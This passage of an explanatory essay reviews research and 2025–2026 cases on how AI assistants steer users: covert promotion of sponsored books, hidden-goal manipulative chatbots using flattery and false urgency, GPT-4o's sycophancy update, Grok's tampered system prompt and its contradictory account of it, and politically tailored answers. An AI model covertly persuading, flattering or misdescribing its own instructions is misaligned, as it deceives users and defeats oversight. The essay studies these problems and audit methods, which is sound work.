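With the warning and the label, 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than without them. This difference was not statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues had planned their sample sizes to detect differences of about 10 points. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of 1 point. The warning and label could therefore have had no effect, or they could have removed about a third of the 34.4 points that persuasion added.

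The comparison is also weak because the two groups came from separate studies. Participants without a label took part in January 2026, and those with one took part in February. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, so large differences between them are unlikely, but they could not randomly assign people across the two studies. This matters more for the small 5.7-point difference than for the 38.8-point gap between search and persuasion, which comes from a single study.

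The detection figures for the labelled version are also hard to interpret. Accuracy was 35.1%, although every sponsored book had a visible label. Some people may have missed the label, but others may have seen it and still answered that the assistant was not biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed which books were sponsored but didn't connect this with the assistant's arguments for them. A label on a book also doesn't show users that the assistant has described the other books unfairly.

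The researchers also found that the assistant sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant, which could undermine the label. On a web page, a visitor can still read the other results despite the label, but in a conversation, the assistant that promotes the product also describes its competitors and answers questions about the label.

However, participants may have been sensible to ignore the label in this experiment. The software chose sponsored books at random from those that matched the participant's request, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit them as any other match. A label might discourage more people if sponsored products were usually worse or more expensive. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because it covered one kind of product and cost participants nothing.

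### Telling people afterwards

Participants could keep their chosen book or exchange it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between the five groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, including the one with labels, and by 3.2 points in the chat with placement. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance.

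Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had created real conviction, because most people who had kept their book still wanted it. But few participants valued their book much, since about two thirds preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. The 5-point fall is also large relative to the number of people who had kept a sponsored book. If 35% of the persuasion group kept their book and 61% of those books were sponsored, about 21 people in every 100 had kept a sponsored book. If the whole fall came from them, nearly a quarter changed their minds after learning the truth.

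Participants in the labelled group already knew that the assistant would promote some books and could see which ones, yet about as many of them changed their minds after the debriefing as in the other persuasion groups. They must have learned something new from the debriefing. It described the experiment as a study of manipulation and the assistant as trying to persuade them, which is more than a label does.

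### Naming the tactics as they happen

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that gives users this kind of explanation during the conversation. They asked 488 Americans to rate how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. Each participant picked a related topic and discussed it with an assistant for seven to ten messages. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a hidden, harmful goal. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. It used tactics such as flattery, false urgency and appeals to authority.

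A random half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the other half used the DISARM interface. After the assistant's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The notice also showed which earlier replies had used a manipulative tactic. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked for more saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might be affecting them and what hidden goal it might serve. A summary tracked the tactics over the whole conversation.

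People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's position, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The true reduction was probably between about 60% and almost 100%, based on the published standard errors.

As in the partisan experiment, every participant talked to an assistant that was trying to persuade them, so nobody knows how far ratings would have drifted without persuasion. Some upward drift is likely, because the software offered people the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate again. If drift accounted for 2 points in each group, DISARM would have cut persuasion from 13.3 points to 1.3, or by 90%. But participants who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them could guess what the researchers hoped to find, so some may have reported less change.

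DISARM also lowered trust, and its effect on trust was larger than its effect on whether people planned to follow the advice. Smith and colleagues measured both before revealing the assistant's goal.

| Rating after the conversation | How much lower with DISARM, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.85 |
| Had good intentions | 0.84 |
| Reliable | 0.78 |
| Capable | 0.52 |
| Plan to act on at least some of the advice | 0.52 |

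The first two ratings are close to benevolence trust, and "capable" is close to competence trust. DISARM users came to doubt the assistant's motives more than its ability, which is reasonable because the tags were about its motives. Their intention to act on the advice fell by about as much as their rating of the assistant's ability. This fits the flood-barrier experiment, where competence trust predicted reliance but emotional trust did not. People may still use advice from someone whose motives they doubt if they think that person knows the subject.

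Belief change was 0.50 standard deviations smaller with DISARM, almost the same as the effect on intended reliance. Trust ratings changed more than either, but this doesn't mean that DISARM failed to protect people's decisions. However, the experiment measured intended reliance and did not observe what anyone did with their money afterwards.

Users rarely challenged the assistant's motives, even when they could see the tags. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from DISARM users and found that 40.5% showed no resistance. Users argued with the content in 28.4% of messages and challenged the assistant's intentions in only 4.6%. People who resisted less moved further towards the assistant's position, but the link was modest and may only reflect that people who were hard to persuade argued more.

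The timing of the disclosure seems to matter too. When the researchers told everyone about the hidden goal at the end, people without DISARM sharply lowered their ratings of the advice but still rated it more favourably than DISARM users did. Participants did not rate the original statement again, so the experiment can't show whether the late disclosure reversed the change in belief.

### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

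Most advertising in major assistants is less intrusive than what either experiment tested. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see labeled ads below ChatGPT's answer. It also says that the ads run on separate systems and that advertisers "have no ability to shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT's responses".

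However, a language model does read the user's chat to suggest suitable ads, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains. If personalisation is on, the system may also use past chats. OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations with advertisers or place ads near personal health, mental health or politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages.

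In September 2026, OpenAI also began testing *Sponsored Agents* with some American advertisers. A user who clicks an ad can start a labelled conversation with a business's sponsored agent. In Schwartz (2026), *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, OpenAI describes this conversation as separate from the original one and from "ChatGPT's independent answers".

Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google was extending the ads to ten more countries in October and that American users would also see them after follow-up questions. Google promises to label the ads "Sponsored". *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertisers in the United States cannot opt out of these follow-up ads.

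Some of Google's newer ad formats appear much closer to the assistant's answer. In May 2026, Google announced Highlighted Answers, along with ads that its Gemini model tailors to a person's question. Both include text about the product that Gemini writes and Google calls an "independent AI explainer". A Highlighted Answer appears inside the assistant's own list of recommendations, and PPC Land's *Google's new AI search ad formats reshape how brands reach buyers* notes that only the "Sponsored" label sets it apart from the unpaid items.

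Google may also add ads to its separate Gemini app. Horne (2026) reported in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google DeepMind was hiring a director to develop ads for the app that would be chosen using several messages from a chat. Microsoft has tested ads in Copilot conversations in its Bing search engine since late 2025, according to The Keyword.

### Ads beside an answer and persuasion within it

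A labelled ad below an answer resembles the placement versions of the book experiment, except that it does not change the assistant's recommendations. Placement had only a small effect in that experiment, so such an ad probably redirects far fewer people than an assistant that tries to persuade them. If OpenAI keeps its promise, advertising will not make the answer above the ad any more slanted.

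A Sponsored Agent is closer to the labelled persuasion version. The user knows that a business is behind the agent and has chosen to talk to it, which may make them more careful than the book buyers were. But clicking also suggests they are interested in the product. The 55.5% figure is a reason not to assume the label makes the agent's arguments harmless. The agent's influence depends heavily on how hard businesses instruct it to sell, and on whether users ask about competing products in the sponsored conversation or return to ChatGPT for that.

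Highlighted Answers fall in between. A label marks the paid item, but the same model writes both the ad's explanation and the ordinary recommendations around it. If Gemini describes the sponsored product as neutrally as the others, the book experiment suggests the ad will have a modest effect. If it writes an enthusiastic paragraph about that product and a flat sentence about each of the others, the effect could be much larger, even with the label.

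Users can't confirm that an answer is free of commercial influence, because they have no unsponsored version to compare it with. In the hidden persuasion group, about 85% of people reported no bias, so the absence of complaints would be poor evidence that a company was keeping its promise not to let sponsors influence answers. None of this suggests that OpenAI or Google has broken that promise.

Labels also can't cover promotion that never passes through an advertising system. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) describes how companies place promotional material in reviews, forums and reference pages that assistants search for evidence. An assistant may then recommend a product because of this material, even though nobody has paid the assistant's provider. American consumer-protection rules require labels on paid ads, but here the provider may not know there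 is anything to label. The paper argues that companies therefore have an incentive to hide their promotion, since only open advertising gets labeled, but it doesn't measure how often hidden promotion works.

### How much disclosure helps

The more a disclosure explained about the assistant's behaviour, the more persuasion it seems to have removed.

| Disclosure | What users learned | Persuasion removed |
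|---|---|---|
| Warning and "Sponsored" label (Salvi and colleagues) | Which books the assistant was promoting | 17%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Strong partisan warning (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | That the assistant might be biased against their party | 28% |
| DISARM (Smith and colleagues) | Which tactic each reply used and what goal it might serve | 78% |

The 17% is the 5.7-point fall divided by the 34.4 points that persuasion added. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 17% concerns choices between similar books and the others concern beliefs. DISARM's users also learned that the assistant might be working against them, which is worse than learning that a novel is sponsored, since a sponsored novel may still be good. Researchers could separate the effects of these differences by adding DISARM's tags to the book task. They would also need to test the parts of DISARM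 separately, since nobody knows whether the first notice, the tags or the explanations accounted for most of its effect.

It is also unclear whether DISARM makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. Every assistant in the experiment was manipulative, so distrusting all of them was the right response. A fair test would include an honest assistant and some false alarms, and measure how much good advice people reject. One reason for concern is that after the study, people in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before, and DISARM users lost more of their belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind.

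The biggest practical obstacle is knowing when to show a warning. Smith and colleagues had the assistant plan its tactic before each reply, and DISARM used the plan. Outsiders don't have such a plan and would have to detect manipulation from the text. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11). Better detectors may be possible, but the 78% figure comes from an interface with access to the assistant's plan.

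Users can sometimes protect themselves without noticing that they are being steered. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) asking for a table removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models it tested. This may help because the assistant has to treat every option similarly, which the persuading assistants did not do with books. But the prompt did not solve the problem when the sponsored product itself was harmful. The tests also measured what models recommended, not what people chose, and users have to think of asking for a table. A table is also more useful for comparing phones than for a question such as whether to risk one's savings.

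A provider is better placed than its users to warn about steering, because it can read the assistant's instructions and any plan the assistant writes. But the provider may also profit from the steering, which gives it a reason not to warn anyone. A user who sees no warning therefore can't tell whether there was no steering or the provider chose not to disclose it.

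## Why influence in private conversations escapes the usual checks

If users don't notice that an assistant is steering them and the provider doesn't disclose it, someone outside the conversation has to find it. Most persuaders have outsiders watching them. Rival papers contradict a newspaper, opponents answer a political advert, and a patient can take a doctor to a tribunal. But outsiders don't see an assistant's advice to one person unless that person shares it.

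### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but the definition also fits companies, and Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a very similar one to AI.

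Accountability in this sense is narrower than the everyday meaning. A company is not accountable merely because it publishes information about itself, since nobody in particular has to examine it. Some consequence must also be possible, or the company is only volunteering information. The consequence doesn't have to be a fine. An ombudsman with no power to punish can still win people redress, and bad publicity can end a career.

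Suppose a city is about to vote on charging drivers to enter the centre, and a resident asks an assistant about the plan. The answer leaves out the best argument for it. The accountable actor has to be the provider, since a program can't be fined or dismissed. Finding the responsible person inside the company may be hard, because the people who choose training data, rate replies and write instructions all shape the answer. Bovens calls this the *problem of many hands*. Courts often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation responsible, and they could treat an AI company the same way.

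The resident is the only possible forum in the conversation. They can ask as many questions as they like, but the assistant answers them and the provider takes no part. To pass judgement, the resident would need to know that an argument was missing, and preferably why. A single lopsided answer may come from chance, the wording of the question, poor sources or an instruction to favour one side, and the resident can't tell which from the text. The only consequence the resident can impose is to stop using the assistant, and they have no reason to do that if they suspect nothing.

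Kun's example of Magna Carta illustrates how much accountability depends on somebody noticing an offence. In 1215 it let any four of 25 elected barons demand redress from the King of England, and the barons could use force if he refused. They had the powers a forum needs, but they could act only on offences that somebody brought to them.

Scrutiny can also affect behavior before it happens. Bovens points out that many actors expect a forum's criticism and adjust their policies beforehand. A provider has less reason to do this if it expects nobody to compare the answers its assistant gives in private conversations.

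### A newspaper, an advert, a doctor and a friend

| Persuader | Who sees the message | Who can reply | What record remains | Who may have to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Anyone who reads it | Rivals, readers and the people it criticises | The published article | The publisher, and sometimes the writer |
| Political advert | Its audience, and usually opponents and reporters | Opposing campaigns and the press | Copies, and in some places a public archive | The campaign or group that paid |
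| Doctor | The patient | The patient, or a second doctor | Medical notes | The doctor, and often the hospital |
| Friend | The person they are talking to | That person | Memory, and perhaps some texts | Usually nobody |
| AI assistant | The user | The user | A chat log, which the provider may also hold | The provider, though how far is a contested legal question |

Doctors are the most useful comparison, because their consultations are as private as conversations with an assistant, yet they are still held accountable. When a patient complains, a disciplinary tribunal can read the notes and, as Bovens describes, try to establish how far the physician's work met professional standards. Patients also often find out that something went wrong, because they stay ill. So privacy alone doesn't explain why assistants escape scrutiny. Assistants also lack an agreed standard for a fair answer, a body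 that applies it, and an event that would lead users to complain.

An assistant's records are more complete than a doctor's, since a chat log contains every word. But each user has only their own log, and only the provider can study millions of them together. Online political adverts once posed a milder version of this problem, because a campaign could show an advert to a few thousand people without its opponents seeing it. Facebook opened a public archive of political adverts in 2018, partly in response to such complaints. An archive works for adverts because everyone who sees one gets the same text. An assistant writes a new answer for each person, so there is no single text to archive.

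Chatbot records can also be hard to obtain when the user is a public official with duties of openness. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, through a freedom-of-information request. The government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

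### One change and millions of separate conversations

Two residents could compare their answers about the road charge, but they wouldn't learn much from a difference. AlgorithmWatch asked language models for evidence-based policy advice in the style of a government official, changing only the politician it was for. In one example, switching between a centre-left and a centre-right politician reversed which policy the model said the evidence "most strongly supports", even though the prompt had repeatedly asked for evidence and any uncertainties. The tests were small, and similar changes often had no such effect. But if changing a name can reverse an answer, users who disagree about what an assistant "thinks" may both be quoting it accurately, and neither can tell whether it leans one way overall.

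The provider, however, can change every conversation at once. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. That month, the company replaced the model behind it in two days. A change can be as small as a line of instructions that users never see. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to talk people into false theories. Removing such a line would presumably increase that ability, without any visible sign.

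Nobody in the conversation has an interest in arguing the other side, either. A campaign that opposes the road charge would rebut a one-sided leaflet, but it never hears what the assistant told the resident. The resident may not object much, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

An invented election illustrates how these features combine. Suppose 2 million voters consult the same assistant, and 1 in 100 of them votes differently as a result:

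2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000 votes

If all 20,000 switch from candidate A to candidate B, the gap between the two changes by 40,000 votes, because A loses each vote and B gains it. Advice from friends could easily change as many votes, but friends lean in different directions. If each switch were equally likely to help A or B, independently of the others, most would cancel out and the gap would typically change by only about 280 votes (2 × √20,000). If 60% of the switches went to B and 40% to A, the gap would still change by 8,000.

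None of the users could see this. Each of the 20,000 had one conversation and then, as far as they could tell, made up their own mind. For the other 1.98 million, the assistant changed nothing. An outside researcher would also struggle to detect the influence. Suppose 5% of voters change their minds during a campaign without using the assistant, compared with 6% of its users. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researcher would need about 8,000 users and 8,000 otherwise similar non-users. Finding similar non-users would be harder than recruiting enough people, because people who ask an assistant how to vote are probably less decided already.

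Something like the lean in this example has happened. About a week before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four well-known chatbots with two established voting-advice websites (*AP warns*, 2025). The chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The research programme AlgoSoc notes that some other parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, and that about one in ten Dutch citizens were likely to ask AI for election advice.

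*Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (The Jakarta Post, 2025) reports that the authority did not think anyone had planned this. The authority measured the chatbots' answers, not their effect on votes. D66, one of the parties the chatbots seldom recommended, came first in the election, so their lean did not decide the result. But D66 finished only about 30,000 votes ahead of the PVV, a smaller gap than the 40,000-vote change in the invented case. A voter who received one recommendation could not know that the chatbot gave much the same one to people with different views.

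### How two faults came to light in 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, such as a baseball player's salary or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Grok replies to posts on the social network X, where anyone can read its answers. The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reports that users noticed the same day and shared screenshots. CNBC then reproduced the replies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

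In that statement, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model reads before it answers. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from bypassing review and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company didn't say who made the change or exactly what it was. Three months earlier, Grok had briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder had also blamed that on an employee's unapproved change.

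Grok gave conflicting answers about its own instructions. When CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea of "white genocide," it said no. On another occasion, it said it had been instructed to accept the narrative as real. An assistant's account of its instructions is also generated text and may be wrong, so asking Grok was no substitute for asking the company.

Outsiders caught this fault quickly because it was public and obviously out of place. If the change had instead made Grok slightly less balanced only in private chats about South African land reform, people asking about baseball would not have seen it, and those who did see it would have had much less reason to take a screenshot.

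Grok's later problems also drew attention through public posts. After it made antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI froze its account on X, but users could still talk to it on a private tab, KEYT reported. The public could not check whether the private version had the same fault. The posts that prompted X to investigate Grok in March 2026 were also public, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

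The second case fits less well with the idea that faults in private conversations stay hidden. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, early usage and internal signals had shown OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. ChatGPT conversations are private, but users had complained publicly, and OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

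OpenAI's own checks had failed before that. The new model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It now says this was "the wrong call". OpenAI thinks users' approval may also have helped to make the model more flattering, because the update added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal.

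OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users noticed anyway, because the change was sudden, affected conversations on every subject and was sometimes embarrassing. Flattery that has always been there is much harder to spot. After the outcry, OpenAI removed the extra flattery, but the ordinary level that Cheng and colleagues found in leading models remained.

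Both companies gave explanations, and OpenAI's was unusually frank, but they did so voluntarily and decided what to include. Regulators and courts can compel a company to hand over documents, but they first need to know that there is something to ask about. Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning praiseworthy conduct, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement in which a forum can hold someone to account. OpenAI's explanation showed some of the virtue but didn't create a mechanism. The next company to find a problem, or OpenAI itself, could choose to say nothing unless a regulator or court asked.

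### Reputation, rivals and the press

The two cases are still evidence that providers face some checks. A handful of screenshots led each company to change its product within days, faster than most regulators could have acted. Users who complain to each other, reporters who test what they hear, and companies that fear losing customers can all discipline a provider without any formal power over it. Rivals can too, as when Sam Altman of OpenAI mocked the Grok episode on X before xAI had responded to it.

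In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that people will come to trust models less if the models prove unreliable, so those that spread lies will lose their power to persuade. That is plausible where users find out about the lies. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, when nobody told participants the answers, an adviser that was always wrong stayed as persuasive as one that was always right.

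Kun cites networking equipment as a case where market pressure works. Manufacturers submit to testing because customers won't buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices. Someone who buys a bad hotspot discovers the problem quickly, but someone who gets slanted advice about a pension may not discover it for twenty years, and with advice about a vote they may never discover it. Competition is therefore a much weaker check on advice. Kun doubts that market pressure or legal requirements are yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

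Users can also ask a second assistant. This would expose a fault like Grok's, which came from one company's prompt. It would have helped less in the Netherlands, where all the chatbots tended towards the same two parties. If assistants lean the same way, perhaps because they learned from similar text, a second opinion makes users more confident but doesn't give them much new information.

The best objection to checking an assistant's influence is that people have always taken private advice from friends, relatives and priests, and nobody audits it, even though some of it is terrible. Few people would want to live in a society where someone did. Treating an assistant's answers as a public matter could also expose what users confide in it, which would be a serious harm. These are good reasons to protect users' conversations, but much weaker reasons to exempt the company that influences all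 those conversations. We leave friends alone partly because no friend advises 2 million voters. A friend also has a life outside the conversation, so people can judge the friend's motives and see how the friend's own choices turned out. And outsiders could examine how a provider instructs and trains its assistant without reading anybody's chats.

### Small effects or poor visibility

All this would matter less if assistants changed few minds outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 American midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and did badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Foreign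 influence operations haven't done better. OpenAI's first report on groups that had used its models for propaganda described five such groups, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far their operations spread.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy because participants have agreed to pay attention, may not hold their views strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that changing someone's mind in conversation is the "easy" part, while getting their attention and shifting a settled view are hard. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. By that estimate, which includes the cost of reaching people, AI is cheaper but not dramatically so.

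Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar view with more doubt, and estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of an average person and an average professional. Linch gives little weight to the AI's success at raising money for Save the Children in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, because the sums were fractions of a pound. Linch takes more seriously a covert experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts that changed people's minds more often than 98% of human users did. Some of the accounts used false identities, including that of a rape victim. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers.

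Most of Tadepalli's evidence is about uninvited messages, and it is good evidence about those. But an assistant's users come to it with a question, so they are already paying attention, and many have no settled view. A provider also pays nothing extra to find them. The obstacles that make campaign chatbots ineffective therefore mostly disappear when a voter opens ChatGPT and asks about the candidates. The experimental conditions that Tadepalli considers unrealistic are fairly ordinary for an assistant.

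The election results are also too imprecise to detect a small effect. If 10 million people voted in the invented election, a 40,000-vote change in the gap would be 0.4 percentage points, a tenth of the four-point polling error in the midterms. That error doesn't rule out a larger effect from the adverts. They could have gained Republicans one point while other things lost them five, and the polls would have missed by the same amount. The midterms do make it unlikely that AI adverts had an enormous effect.

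The less likely an effect is to leave evidence, the less we learn from finding none. Suppose we start out thinking AI persuasion is equally likely to have a moderate political effect or almost none. If a moderate effect would leave visible traces 70% of the time, finding none reduces its probability from 50% to 23% (0.3 / 1.3). If it would leave traces only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47% (0.9 / 1.9). These percentages are invented, but campaign adverts seem closer to the first case and private advice to the second. In a study by Costello and colleagues, an AI that had argued against conspiracy theories had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while one that had argued for conspiracy theories had little. People may therefore adopt a false belief in private without posting about it, which is another reason to expect few traces.

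There are also good reasons to think assistants' political effects really are small at present. In most experiments, researchers told the AI to argue one side as hard as it could, and there is no sign that the major providers tell their assistants to do this in elections. Most of the opinion change Hackenburg and colleagues measured disappeared within five to ten months. The Dutch result suggests that voters can largely ignore a lean shared by several chatbots, or at least that too few of them consulted chatbots for it to dominate. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the largest experiments, says real-world impacts "remain uncertain".

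Evidence of influence from unsolicited political messages is probably missing because the effects are small, but for assistants that people choose to consult, it is missing mostly because nobody outside the companies has looked in a way that could detect a 1-in-100 change. The companies are better placed to do so. Before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI compared it with the old one by giving it to a small number of users and recording whether they liked it. A similar comparison could record whether the two groups came away with different opinions.

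## How influence can be measured from outside and inside a company

Outsiders can script or simulate users, run trials with volunteers, or ask people to donate old conversations. Only the provider can draw a random sample of its users' real conversations, or give those users two versions of the assistant and compare the results.

An *audit* is a structured test of an assistant's behaviour or effects against a stated standard. Behaviour is easier to test than effects. An auditor can show that an assistant favours one pension fund using only its answers, but showing that it moves people's savings into that fund also requires knowing what those people would have done without the assistant.

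| Method | What it needs | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted or simulated users | Access to the assistant | How answers vary with the question and the user | Whether anyone is persuaded |
| Randomised trials | Consenting participants, often thousands | How far a conversation moves people | What the assistant does outside the trial |
| Donated transcripts | Users willing to share private chats | What happened in long, real conversations | How common it is |
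| Analysis by the provider | The provider's own records | How often a behaviour occurs in the product | What users believed before and did afterwards |

### Simulated users

The cheapest method is to have a language model play the user. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) used it in *Spontaneous Persuasion* to measure how often assistants use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into a one-sentence question. A model then continued the conversation as the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. Five assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, replied under either minimal instructions or an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. This produced 40 × 15 × 5 × 2 = 6,000 conversations.

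Another model labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. With minimal instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one. The most common was "logical appeal", in 68.9% of replies, followed by "framing" in 34.3%. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of replies overall.

To compare the assistants with humans, the researchers labelled 372 of the most popular comments on the same Reddit posts. Only 63.4% contained a persuasive technique, and 22.6% used logical appeal. The commenters relied more than the assistants on negative emotions and personal testimony, and occasionally made threats, which the assistants never did.

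The near-100% figure mostly reflects a broad definition that counts giving a reason as a logical appeal. It is hard to explain anything to a beginner without giving reasons. Assistants also tend to write long replies, which are more likely to contain at least one technique. Because the users were simulated, the study could measure how often assistants used these techniques, but not whether they changed anyone's beliefs. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

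Comparing the two sets of instructions is more useful to an auditor. When told to persuade, assistants invited the user to reflect in 3.7% of replies, down from about 21%, and used framing 18 percentage points more often. A similar change in a commercial assistant might mean that someone had told it to sell, though other changes to the model could have the same result.

Simulated users also differ from real ones. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared 1,000 real conversations with simulations of the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a detailed character, wrote 2,102. Simulated users generally gave more praise and volunteered more about themselves. One model trained on real chats wrote 90 words, so simulated users need not be long-winded, but they may still differ in other ways. *Mind the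 Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators excessively cooperative. In *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), the assistant's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

These comparisons mainly covered tasks such as returning a purchase. Simulated users' excessive cooperation is probably a bigger problem in tests of persuasion, where the result depends on how much people resist. A simulated user saying it has changed its mind is poor evidence that a person would have done the same.

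### Political slant depends on who is asking

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by writing the user's messages in advance. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used 7,500 scripted conversations with six models from different companies. Over seven messages, the user revealed a randomly assigned view on a topic such as abortion or climate change. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a clear answer. Two language models scored each position from 0 to 10 and counted refusals separately.

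GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93% of its answers. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, it averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position all 900 times. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but refused almost everyone else. All six models adapted to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, and five of the six held firm on climate change and Nazism, so the abortion results don't simply reflect an inability to agree or refuse.

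A single score for political slant can hide whether an assistant gives balanced answers, refuses to answer, or tells people what they already think. Suppose 5 is neutral and higher scores are more liberal. An assistant that scores 9 with liberals and 1 with conservatives averages 5 if it has equal numbers of each. An assistant that gives everyone a balanced answer also scores 5, as does one that always refuses, if the auditor scores refusals as neutral. All three would pass a test of average neutrality.

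GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did the scoring and were also among the models tested, but the main results held with either one's scores alone. A bigger limitation is that Timoneda accessed the three commercial models through the interface that programmers use. The consumer apps could behave differently because they may add instructions and saved information about the user.

A test may not be neutral even if it includes no information about the user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions from political surveys. They compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans on the 500 questions that divided the parties most.

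| What the model read about the person asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

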